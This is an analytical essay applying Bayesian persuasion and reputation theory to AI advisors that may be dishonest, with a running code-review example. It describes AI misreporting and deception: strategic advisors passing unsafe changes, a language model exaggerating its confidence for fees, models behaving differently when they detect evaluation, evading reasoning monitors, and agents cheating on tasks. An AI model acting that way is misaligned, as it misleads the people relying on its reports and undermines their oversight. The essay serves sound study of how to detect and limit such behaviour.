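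Deployment rises from 0% of changes to 75%. Per 100 changes, the principal gains 60 from the safe ones and loses 4 × 15 = 60 on the unsafe ones, so her net gain is zero. Full disclosure would have given her an average of 0.6 per change.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses what to investigate but must report the full result. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence, and she knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

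The two examples share a pattern that holds quite generally. When the decision maker takes the action the advisor likes least, she is certain that it is right. If the AI were calling some safe changes "unsafe", it could call them "safe" instead, which would make "safe" both more frequent and more credible. When she takes an action the advisor likes better, she is usually indifferent between it and one the advisor likes less. If she strictly preferred to deploy, the AI could call a few more unsafe changes "safe" and she would still deploy.

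### The concave envelope

The principal's possible beliefs after the report, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior. Here, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction: for any distribution of beliefs with the right average, there is a policy that produces it. The advisor can therefore choose the distribution first and then work out the reports.

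The best beliefs for the AI to induce can be read from a graph of its payoff against the principal's probability of safety. The payoff is 0 below 0.8 and 1 from 0.8 up. A policy that leads to two beliefs gives the AI a weighted average of the payoffs at those beliefs, which is the height at the prior of the straight line between the two points. The highest average the AI can get is the height at the prior of the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.8, then stays at 1. The best beliefs are the ends of that line, 0 and 0.8, and the line's height at the prior of 0.6 is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

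Full disclosure is best for the AI if the graph is convex (curving upward), and silence is best if the graph is concave. Suppose the principal releases a change to a share of customers equal to her probability that it is safe, which is 0.6 before any advice. If the AI's payoff is the square of that share, it averages 0.6 under full disclosure and 0.36 under silence. If the payoff is the square root of the share, it averages 0.6 under full disclosure and 0.77 under silence.

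In the running example, the AI would disclose everything if the penalty for failures were large enough. Suppose it gains 1 from each deployment and loses c if the deployed change fails. When c is above 1, passing an unsafe change hurts the AI, so its best policy is to report honestly. When c is 0.9, passing an unsafe change still gives it a net gain of 0.1, so its best policy is to pass 37.5% of unsafe changes, the same share as with no penalty.

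The principal can even get less information when her interests are closer to the AI's. If her loss from a failed change were 1 instead of 4, their interests would be closer, and she would deploy even without advice, so the AI would do best to tell her nothing.

### Calibrated reports that leave out what matters

The AI could attach a probability to each verdict, 0.8 for the changes it passes and 0 for the rest. These probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 75 changes in the first group are safe and none of the 25 in the second are. The principal would have the right model of the AI and apply Bayes' rule correctly, which would protect her from losing on average but gain her none of the 0.6 that the AI's knowledge is worth. She would also have no margin for error. If the AI passed half of the unsafe changes, she would lose an average of 0.2 per change by following it.

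*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a calibration test can even help the advisor. In the model, an expert forecasts an event in every period. The decision maker trusts the current forecast as long as past forecasts match past frequencies closely enough, and otherwise punishes the expert. If the punishment is severe enough, an expert who knows the true probabilities earns as much in the long run as one who could commit to a policy.

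They illustrate the test with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% also passes the test, while one who announces 100% and 0% fails. In general, the expert can merge truthful forecasts in any way that leaves each merged forecast right on average. The decision maker could notice the merging only if he knew how sharp an honest forecast could have been. If he instead drops the test and avoids actions that have worked out badly in the past, the expert can do at least as well against many such learning rules, and sometimes better.

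The principal can defend herself better by being harder to persuade. If the AI's developer believed that she would deploy a change only when its probability of being safe reached 0.95, the AI's best policy would pass just 7.9% of unsafe changes, and she would gain 0.47 per change. Her threat to ignore a laxer AI is fairly believable, because she gains nothing by following the 37.5% policy. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about long-term relationships in *Information Bargaining*. They attribute most of the advisor's leverage to proposing a policy first, and they expect decision makers to bargain if the advisor cannot secure that position. A large customer can move first by setting its accuracy standard before vendors train their models.

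### Is a deployed model committed to a policy?

Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian persuasion applies to AI. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume that it does. Their model is mainly about competition among several AIs. Each developer commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, and the paper suggests that fixing a model's weights and deploying it is such a commitment. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk is the right model instead, because a language model communicates after seeing the input and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

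The first of these grounds is weak, because the advisor in Bayesian persuasion also speaks after seeing the facts. Only the rule has to be chosen beforehand. The second ground is much stronger. Lin and colleagues divide commitment into three parts: the advisor decides on a policy before the facts are known, honestly tells the decision maker what it is, and then follows it. Fixed weights, with fixed instructions and settings, determine how probable every reply is, so they supply the first and third parts, but not the second, because nobody can tell what the policy is by inspecting the weights.

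The other two parts are of little use without the second. If the principal can't distinguish an AI that passes 37.5% of unsafe changes from one that passes them all, the developer does better by training the latter. The outcome is then the same as in cheap talk, with the developer as the strategic player. Cheap talk is therefore a better model than Bayesian persuasion unless the principal can check the policy.

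The AI's description of its policy is no substitute for checking that policy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced an action and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of broken announcements were ones the agent had already privately planned to break. The same model ranged from perfect honesty to breaking almost every announcement, depending on the game. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk.

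Even if customers have checked an AI's policy, a later update could change it. Suppose the principal tests one version of an AI but thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer has since replaced it with one that always says "safe". She will then deploy on "safe" only if the tested version passes at most 22% of unsafe changes. If the chance of a replacement is above 37.5%, no test result could persuade her to deploy on the AI's advice. The same ceiling applies to an AI that may be dishonest, with the chance of dishonesty in place of the chance of replacement. Fixed weights therefore work as a commitment only while the customer can be sure of getting the tested version.

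Hidden instructions have the same effect without any change to the weights. In the flight-booking experiment described earlier, a few lines from the operator made models favor sponsored flights. A customer who tests a model without the operator's instructions is testing a different policy from the one she will face. A vendor would count as committed only if it fixed both the instructions and the weights and let someone verify them.

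A contract could replace some of this verification. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers an advisor that can't commit to a disclosure policy but can sign an enforceable promise to give up money after certain outcomes. The advisor can reproduce the results of Bayesian persuasion by promising to give up enough money after every outcome that its policy rules out.

Sometimes the principal can observe only how often the AI says "safe". In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask which policies an advisor would stick to if it could secretly change them without changing how often it sends each message. An advisor whose payoff depends only on the decision maker's actions would stick to any policy. For example, an AI that only wants deployments gains nothing by failing a safe change and passing an unsafe one in its place. But a used-car seller who would rather keep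 the good cars gains from such a swap, and in Lin and Liu's example, buyers who understand this never buy. A vendor that also earned fees for repairing failed deployments would be tempted to make the same kind of swap.

This suggests that a principal who knows that 60% of changes are safe could accept only 60 "safe" verdicts per 100 changes. An AI that only wants deployments would then neither gain nor lose by giving all 60 verdicts to safe changes, so it would still need some small reason to prefer the truth, such as a penalty for lying.

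The principal can make one check without settling which model applies. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an advisor does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication. With a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, a principal with a correct model of her AI therefore can't deploy more than 75% of changes in the long run, however the AI communicates. If she deploys 85%, either more changes are safe than she thought or she trusts the AI too much.

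### Sampling the model many times

A principal can question an AI far more often than she can question a human expert, and this can defeat the 37.5% policy. The policy randomly passes some unsafe changes and stops others that are no different. Kamenica and Lin (2024) proved that, outside of special cases, an advisor benefits from commitment only if it benefits from randomizing. But if the AI randomizes afresh in each session, the principal can submit the same change five times. A safe change passes every time, while an unsafe one passes all five times with probability 0.7%. If she deploys only after five "safe" verdicts, she gains 0.59 per change, almost as much as with full disclosure.

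The developer could prevent this by tying the verdict to an irrelevant detail, such as a file name, so that the AI always gives the same answer for the same change. The principal would then have to vary such details between submissions. Repeated submissions also don't help if the AI always answers "safe".

She can also run the AI on old changes whose outcomes she knows. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study a decision maker who doesn't reason about the advisor's motives but learns what its messages mean from a limited sample of past cases. The advisor knows the sample size when it chooses its policy. A policy that leaves her exactly at her threshold is risky for the advisor, because in about half of all samples the record will fall slightly below that threshold. The advisor therefore gives her more information than it otherwise would.

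Suppose the principal tests the AI on 100 old changes and deploys changes the AI calls safe if at least 80% of those it passed in the test were safe. If the AI still passes every safe change, it does best to pass about 19% of unsafe ones, half the earlier 37.5%. The principal then gains about 0.29 per change instead of nothing. With a much larger sample, the AI could move back toward 37.5% with little risk of failing the test, and her gain would shrink toward zero.

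The advisor's policy here depends on how much data the principal has, so more data doesn't always help her as it would against a fixed policy. Sood and Best find that for many problems in which the advisor cares only about the action, some finite sample is best for the principal. Small samples can also do harm. Even an advisor with identical interests may lump a rare case together with a common one, because the principal would see too few examples of the rare case to learn a separate message for it. A principal who understands the AI's motive can collect as much data as possible and demand a stricter standard, which forces the AI to leave the same margin as limited data would.

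Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, studied the same problem from the advisor's side and bounded how much the advisor loses when the receiver has to learn its policy over k rounds. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but it grows with the number of messages and as the receiver's beliefs approach the point where she would change her decision. When they optimized a system of safety alerts for citizens who learn from experience, the optimized system used fewer messages and made the best response to each one clearer.

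### How much a single misaligned advisor leaves for the principal

The principal gains nothing from the 37.5% policy, but she might do better if each report covers many questions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a case in which the facts are a string of n bits, such as n software changes marked 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The principal guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI commits to a policy that she knows, and it sees the whole string. It wants her to guess 1 as often as possible, regardless of the truth.

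She is guaranteed only R₀, her expected score from the prior alone, because she can always ignore the AI. The paper's main theorem limits how much more she can get. If the AI uses a policy that is best for itself, her expected score is at most

(n + R₀)/2

which is halfway between R₀ and a perfect score. Since R₀ is at least n/2, she can get at most 1.5 times R₀.

The proof first limits the combined score of the principal and the AI. For each bit, the principal gets a point if her guess is correct, and the AI gets a point if her guess is 1. Both can score only if the bit is 1, so the more the AI gets in total, the less she can get. The proof then shows that the AI can always get a fairly high score. The AI can draw a second string at random from the prior and tell the principal that the truth is one of the two strings, without revealing which. She finds them equally probable, so she is willing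 to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best policy must earn it at least as much as this one, which caps her score.

If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one as a separate persuasion problem, and the principal gains nothing and gets exactly R₀. If they are correlated, a message that raises her probability for one bit may lower it for another, so the AI can't always keep all her beliefs where it wants them. In the paper's six-bit example, the AI gets an average of 5 guesses of 1, compared with 5.8 if the bits had the same individual probabilities but were independent. The principal gains the 0.8 that the AI loses, and scores 3.9 instead of 3.1.

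The ratio in this example is 39/31, or about 1.26. Nobody has found a case that reaches 1.5, so the largest possible ratio is somewhere between 1.26 and 1.5. The theorem also assumes that both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad, which isn't true in the running example. The theorem implies that a single misaligned advisor with perfect information may leave a principal no better off than if she had never asked.

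### Language models as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this theory to design a test of how well language models persuade. The test used 475 claims from four collections of human arguments and debates. For each claim, one model tried to move another toward endorsing it, in either one message or three rounds of conversation. Positions were on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

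With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, stronger models persuaded better, and they persuaded much more over three rounds than with one message. DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim. This roughly matches the theory, since a receiver who is far from changing her mind is hard to move.

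Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 examples. They rewarded it for moving Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two other receivers as well. They used two training methods, which produced similar results, and the table gives the average gains in points for one of them.

| Receiver | Messages | Small model before training | Small model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
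|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three rounds | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three rounds | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | One | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | Three rounds | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training made the small model more persuasive to all three receivers, so at least some of what it learned carried over to receivers it hadn't trained on. But the choice of receiver often mattered more than the training. A single message from the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

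These experiments resemble Bayesian persuasion less than the name suggests. The persuading model writes its message after seeing the case, and the receiver never learns its policy. Many of the claims are controversial opinions with no agreed answer, so one can't calculate the best possible policy for comparison. Like the simulated juror in the last section, the receivers moved further on average than a Bayesian with a correct model of the persuader would, apart from small shifts that the scale's steps could explain. Mistral's large shifts after one message from a weak persuader look more like credulity.

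To check whether their receiver was reasonable, the researchers asked 45 people to judge 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the receiver Llama-3.1-8B. The judges mostly found that Llama-3.1-8B changed its position in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. But it was the hardest of the three receivers to persuade, so the check provides little evidence about the other two. The results support the claim that training can make a model more persuasive to listeners who don't consider its motives. They are weaker evidence that models have learned the policies Kamenica and Gentzkow describe.

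## Learning from the record whether an advisor is honest

A principal who keeps using the same AI eventually sees how some of its verdicts turn out. Each outcome is evidence about both the AI's honesty and its competence, and the same mistake can affect the principal's estimates of the two very differently.

### Updating on honesty and ability together

In the running example, the AI is either honest or wants deployment and always says "safe". Suppose the principal is also unsure how able it is. An able honest AI passes 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones, while a less able honest AI passes 60% and 40%. She starts with a probability of 0.8 that the AI is honest and, independently, 0.5 that it is able. The table shows her beliefs after one observation if she updates the probabilities of honesty and ability jointly, as she did earlier with honesty and safety.

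| What the principal learns | Probability that the AI is honest | Probability that it is able |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| It said "safe" and the change was safe | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| It said "safe" and the change was unsafe | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| It said "unsafe" and the change was safe | 1 | 0.20 |
| It said "unsafe" and the change was unsafe | 1 | 0.60 |
| It was wrong about how long the tests would take | 0.80 | 0.20 |

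A false "safe" lowers the principal's belief in both the AI's honesty and its ability, while a false alarm lowers only the belief in its ability, since only an honest AI ever says "unsafe". For the last row, suppose an able AI predicts the length of a test run correctly 90% of the time and a less able one 60%. An AI that wants deployment has no reason to distort this prediction, so it errs as often as an honest AI of the same ability. An error therefore lowers the principal's belief in the AI's ability without changing the belief in its honesty. In general, a failure changes the belief in the AI's honesty only if honest and dishonest AIs would produce it at different rates.

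Correct "safe" verdicts slightly lower her belief in the AI's honesty, since an AI that always says "safe" gets every safe change right. "Unsafe" verdicts provide the best evidence of honesty, but she learns whether they were correct only if she tests changes she has decided not to deploy.

If an AI said "safe" every time, then after ten verdicts the principal would put the probability that it is honest at about 0.01, even before seeing any outcomes. An AI that cares about later decisions would therefore do better to tell the truth some of the time.

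### An enemy that tells the truth for now

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an advisor of this kind. In Valsecchi's summary, the decision maker doesn't know whether the expert is a "friend" or an "enemy", but can verify the expert's information after each round. The expert builds credibility by giving accurate and valuable information, and an enemy can later use that credibility to mislead the decision maker.

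An example with two software changes shows when a dishonest AI would tell the truth. Suppose both types of AI can tell for certain whether a change is safe, and the principal believes the AI is honest with probability 0.8. A dishonest AI gains 1 if the first change is deployed and 10 if the second is. If it calls an unsafe first change safe, the failure exposes it, and it gains 1 but loses the chance to gain 10. It therefore tells the truth about the first change and says "safe" about the second whatever it finds. The principal can work this out and still deploy the second change, because the probability that the change is safe, given that the AI says so, is 0.88.

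The principal has learned nothing about the AI's honesty from the accurate first report, since an honest and a dishonest AI would both have made it. If the valuable change had come first, the dishonest AI would have lied about it, and a failure would have exposed the AI before the second decision. The principal learns most from cases in which a dishonest AI would gain by lying, so a long record of accurate advice on minor matters is weak evidence about how the AI will behave on a major one.

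The enemy's restraint also depends on how likely the principal is to keep using it. In the example, the AI does better to lie about the first change if the chance that the principal will still be using it for the second is below 10%. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The principal or the advisor may also be able to choose the stakes. Atakan et al. (2020) give the example of an investor who decides how much to save before getting advice on where to put it, and note that in other relationships the advisor controls the stakes through the opportunities it offers.

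### A friend that misreports to look unbiased

A well-meaning advisor can also lie to protect its reputation. In *Political Correctness*, Stephen Morris (2001) considers an advisor that wants exactly what the decision maker wants, though she suspects it of favoring one decision. The advisor values its reputation only because it wants her to listen to its advice later.

Suppose the principal's probability that the AI is honest is 0.6, and an honest AI never errs. A "safe" verdict then raises the probability of safety to 0.79, just too low for her to deploy. If the AI said "unsafe" even once, she would conclude that it was honest and follow all its later advice, which would gain her 0.6 per change. An honest AI that shares her goals would therefore do well to call the first change "unsafe" even if it was safe. She loses nothing from the lie, because she wouldn't have deployed the change anyway.

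This can't last, since a dishonest AI would do the same and "unsafe" would no longer be evidence of honesty. But whenever one report looks better for the advisor's reputation than another, an advisor that cares enough about its reputation will send it regardless of the facts. Morris shows that when this concern is strong enough, the advisor conveys no information in equilibrium. A principal who treats every warning as a sign of integrity, as in the table above, gives even a well-meaning AI a reason to issue false warnings.

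### An advisor that wants to look able

Some advisors don't care what the principal decides but want her to think they are competent. Valsecchi describes a model of this by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen (2006), in which an evaluator judges an expert's ability by comparing the expert's message with what happened. If the evaluator expects honest reports, the expert typically gains by misreporting. In the most informative equilibrium, the expert uses only two messages, so it can convey the direction of its information but not the strength. A principal who needs a probability of at least 0.8 might therefore hear "probably safe" whether the AI's evidence supports 0.7 or 0.95.

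Communication fails completely in this model when the answer is nearly certain beforehand, whereas in ordinary cheap talk it fails when interests are too far apart. If a fault is rare, occurring in say one change in a hundred, a reviewer whose main aim is to be right has an incentive to report "no fault" even when it has some evidence of one.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. A ball came from one of two equally probable urns. In the informative urn, each ball's shell and core were the same color, and in the other, the two colors were unrelated. A reporter saw the shell's color and sent a report about it, and an evaluator then saw the report and the core's color. The reporter's pay rose with the probability the evaluator assigned to the informative urn.

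Suppose 80% of cores are blue and the reporter sees an orange shell. The core is then blue with probability 0.57. An evaluator who believes the report will assign the informative urn a probability of 2/3 if the report matches the core and 0 if it doesn't. The reporter's expected assessment is therefore 0.38 if it reports blue and 0.29 if it truthfully reports orange. If 60% of cores are blue, the probability of a blue core after an orange shell falls to 0.33, and reporting orange gives the higher expected assessment, 0.44 compared with 0.22. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium only if at most 75% of cores are blue.

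Experienced reporters planned to tell the truth 37% of the time when 80% of cores were blue and 49% of the time when 60% were. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but misreporting was common even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, 30% mostly told the truth in both, and 15% switched as the theory predicts. Reporters learned to tell the truth when 60% of cores were blue and the human evaluators were replaced by a computer that believed every report.

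The evaluators made a mistake that a principal could easily make too. After a blue report that turned out wrong, they put the probability of the informative urn at 35% on average when 60% of cores were blue and at 30% when 80% were. The second figure should have been the higher one, because reporters misreported more in that condition and a wrong report was therefore weaker evidence about the quality of their information. Meloso and colleagues show that people would react this way if they mistook accuracy for truthfulness.

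Other experiments suggest that advisors may gain less from managing their reputations than the theory assumes. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) gave 307 participants computerized advisors that were equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin flip. When 70% of balls were green, the advice "blue" should have lowered the probability that an advisor was perfect to 0.38, and "green" should have raised it to 0.58. About half of the participants didn't change their opinion of the advisor, although they used its advice.

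Doubts about both honesty and ability create a further difficulty when an advisor speaks repeatedly about the same question, because it may look biased if it repeats itself and ignorant if it changes its mind. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, found both reactions in an experiment in which the advisor's evidence accumulated over time. In conditions where theory predicted that people would always follow the advice, they followed it about 75% of the time. They followed it less after a revision or many repetitions. Both effects were weaker when the advisor was an automated agent. An honest AI that receives new evidence should revise its advice, so a principal who penalizes revision in itself discourages honest reporting.

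### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that does tasks for a fee and whose honesty and ability are both uncertain. For each task, the AI reports high or low confidence, and the principal either delegates the task or does it herself.

In the version used in the experiment, a completed task is worth 1. The principal can do the task herself at a cost of 0.5 and always succeed, or delegate it to the AI for a fee of 0.1, which she pays whether or not the AI succeeds. The AI succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating is worth 0.75 to her on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the task herself. She delegates if she thinks the AI's probability of success is at least 0.6.

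The AI knows whether each task is easy or hard for it. An able AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest AI always reports the truth, while a strategic one maximizes its fees. The game has two rounds, and the principal must delegate a task to see whether the AI succeeds at it.

In the last round, a strategic AI has no further use for its reputation, so it claims high confidence every time. Let h be the probability that the AI is honest, and assume that its honesty is independent of its ability. A high report then multiplies the odds that a task is easy for the AI by 1/(1 − h), the same ceiling that applied to a "safe" verdict from an AI that might be dishonest. The principal needs odds of 1.8 to delegate. If she thinks half of tasks are easy for the AI, she delegates after a high report only if h is at least 0.44.

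#### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose that in the first round the principal expected even strategic AIs to report honestly. She would then take a high report to mean that the task was easy. If the AI failed, she would attribute the failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, and her opinion of the AI wouldn't change. A strategic AI with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without the damage to its reputation that would have kept it honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, provided the two sides don't settle in the last round on an outcome that is worse for both.

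A strategic AI can exaggerate more when the principal trusts it more, because a failure then does it less harm. When she puts both honesty and ability at 0.9, for example, her trust is strong enough to survive a failure, so the AI claims high confidence on every hard task.

Suppose one failure would cost the AI the next fee, and let δ be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Bluffing on a hard task earns it the first fee but loses it the second with probability 0.85, so it always bluffs if δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46.

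A more patient AI bluffs some of the time. If it never bluffed, a failure wouldn't put future delegation at risk, so it would gain by bluffing. If it always did, a failure would lose it more in future delegation than the bluff gained. With honesty at 0.7 and ability at 0.5, it bluffs on 33% of hard tasks, the rate at which a failure leaves the principal indifferent between delegating again and not. More patience doesn't lower this rate. It only changes how often she delegates again after a failure, which is 61% of the time at δ = 0.25.

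If the AI is as likely to be honest as strategic, and as likely to be more able as less able, the bluffing rate is 65%. A low report reveals that the task is hard, which suggests a less able AI. The report must therefore make the AI seem honest enough to offset seeming less able, and it can do so only if most strategic AIs would have bluffed.

There is also a narrow region in which the AI under-reports its confidence. This benefits the AI only if the principal treats low reported confidence as the better sign. The AI then reports low confidence on easy tasks to get the work, and high confidence on some hard ones so that the principal rejects it and never sees it fail. Honest AIs always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic AIs can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires h to be below one half, whatever the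 fee or the value of the task.

#### What a language model did

The researchers had the language model gpt-oss-120b play the AI's role 4,000 times, across 100 combinations of reputation and patience. They gave it its true probability of success, so any false report was deliberate rather than a result of miscalibration. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

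The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In the states where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. When the principal was certain to delegate, the model put the probability at 0.68 on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when its reputation was secure. A model with a more accurate picture of the principal might therefore have bluffed more.

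The prompt told the model that it was "strategic" and that its signal need not match the truth. The 56% is therefore good evidence of how this model acts when given a motive to exaggerate, but poor evidence of how often it would acquire one by itself. The rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five prompts, and the published figures come from the prompt that produced the least exaggeration.

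The researchers then gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once inside the game, and did not tell the model its chance of success.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers | 0.29 | 0.14 |
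| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The third row matters more than the higher confidence. A principal can subtract a constant exaggeration, but here the model's confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. Its answers also got worse, and the experiment doesn't show why.

#### What the exaggeration costs

Arghal and colleagues calculated that, over two rounds under the 56% policy, a principal who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gain from delegating to a perfectly honest AI. Of this loss, 71% (48% of the gain) is due to information that the reports no longer contain, so no principal could recover it by interpreting them better. A principal who knew the AI's reporting policy and had the right beliefs about its type could recover the other 20% of the gain.

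Strategic reporting can hide the information a principal needs to decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose the principal knows that the AI is strategic and that half of tasks are easy for it. The AI reports high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. After a high report, the task is easy with probability 0.64 and the AI succeeds with probability 0.596, just under her threshold of 0.6 for delegating. Her best response is therefore never to delegate, although half of the tasks are worth delegating.

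The unrecoverable share of the loss rises with trust, from 59% when h is 0.1 to 95% when h is 0.9. If every AI is strategic, a principal who believes the reports does worse than she would with no AI unless at least 64% of the AIs are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the gain. These figures hold the AI's reporting policy fixed, so they show the limits of skepticism but not of arrangements that would change what the AI reports.

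### Can a test expose an expert who knows nothing?

A principal could test an expert instead of waiting for a record to build up, but it is harder than it seems to design a test that an honest expert would pass and an impostor would fail. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) considers an expert who announces probabilities for an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. The tester states beforehand which outcomes would refute each possible announcement. A fair test must give an honest expert a high chance of passing, say 95%, according to the expert's own probabilities.

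If the tester allows any opinion that satisfies the standard axioms of subjective probability, an expert who knows nothing can pass every such test with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever happens. He does this by drawing his announcement at random from a suitable distribution. The proof treats the test as a game in which nature picks the true probabilities and the expert tries to pass. If he knew nature's choice, he could announce it and pass with probability 95%. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single random strategy does nearly as well whatever nature chooses.

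The tester can again reject an expert if she restricts the opinions experts may announce. She permits only opinions for which data eventually produce consensus, meaning that two people who update by Bayes' rule from compatible initial opinions end up making nearly the same predictions. Ordinary probability models have this property. The excluded opinions are mathematically exotic, but the axioms allow them, and an expert could use them to avoid rejection.

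Under this restriction, a simple test works. The tester picks one sequence of outcomes in advance, for example that every change turns out safe, and rejects the expert if outcomes follow it until the expert's own probability for the run so far has dropped below 5%. An expert who gives each change an independent 0.6 chance of being safe fails if the first six are all safe, since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047. The expert can't escape by becoming ever more confident in the chosen sequence, because the model doesn't allow a positive probability for any single infinite sequence.

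This restores less than a principal would want. If the first change turns out unsafe, every advisor passes, including the impostor. Pomatto and colleagues prove only that some possible course of events would expose him, and that course may be unlikely.

A principal with an AI and an archive of past changes can do better, because she isn't limited to a single sequence of events she knows nothing about. She can shuffle 50 old changes that were safe with 50 that weren't and ask the AI whether each one is safe. An AI that can't tell them apart will, on average, approve the same share of both groups, whatever strategy it uses. The test can therefore expose an AI's ignorance, but it can't reveal a motive to mislead if a capable AI chooses to answer honestly during the test.

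### Do test records carry over to real use?

To apply a test result to real decisions, the principal has to treat test cases and real cases as exchangeable. This means her probability for any pattern of right and wrong reports would stay the same if test cases were swapped with real ones. The assumption fails if the AI can recognize a test and has a reason to behave differently in it.

Suppose an honest AI never errs. An AI seeking deployment reports honestly if it detects the test, which happens with probability d, and otherwise says "safe" every time. A perfect test record then multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1/d, no matter how many cases the test contains. If d is 0.5, the principal's probability that the AI is honest rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If d is 0.9, it rises only to 0.82.

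She can do much better by hiding test cases one at a time among real work, so that the AI has to recognize each of them separately. Even if it recognizes each with probability 0.9, twenty unsafe test changes that it correctly rejects would multiply the odds by about 8 and raise her probability to 0.97. This works only if whether the AI recognizes one test is independent of whether it recognizes the others. If all the test cases share a detail that identifies them as tests, the twenty rejections together multiply the odds by only 1/d.

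Recent models make this a practical concern. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), states that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. These findings don't show whether the improvement is real or whether the model behaved better because it recognized more of the simulations. A principal should therefore give GPT-6.2 Astra's good results less weight than the same results from a model that never noticed it was being tested.

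She still needs a prior on honesty, and published test results are better than a guess. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table gives five of these cheating rates, and the last column shows what each would imply in the running example if cheating meant saying "safe" regardless of the code and the AI otherwise passed 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones.

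| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | Probability of safety after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.68 |

The principal would deploy on the advice of any of the first three models, but not on the advice of the other two. The rates differ so much that a single prior for "an AI" makes little sense. Grouping models by company, as she might to estimate their honest errors, would also predict cheating poorly, since two Google models have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%.

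An average rate is also not the probability that a model is dishonest, because models that behave very differently can have the same average. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, close to Claude Fable 5.2's result, and so would a model that cheated at random in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model might be completely reliable or completely unreliable as a code reviewer, depending on which scenario it cheated in. The principal should therefore look for the scenario most like her own task before she uses the average.

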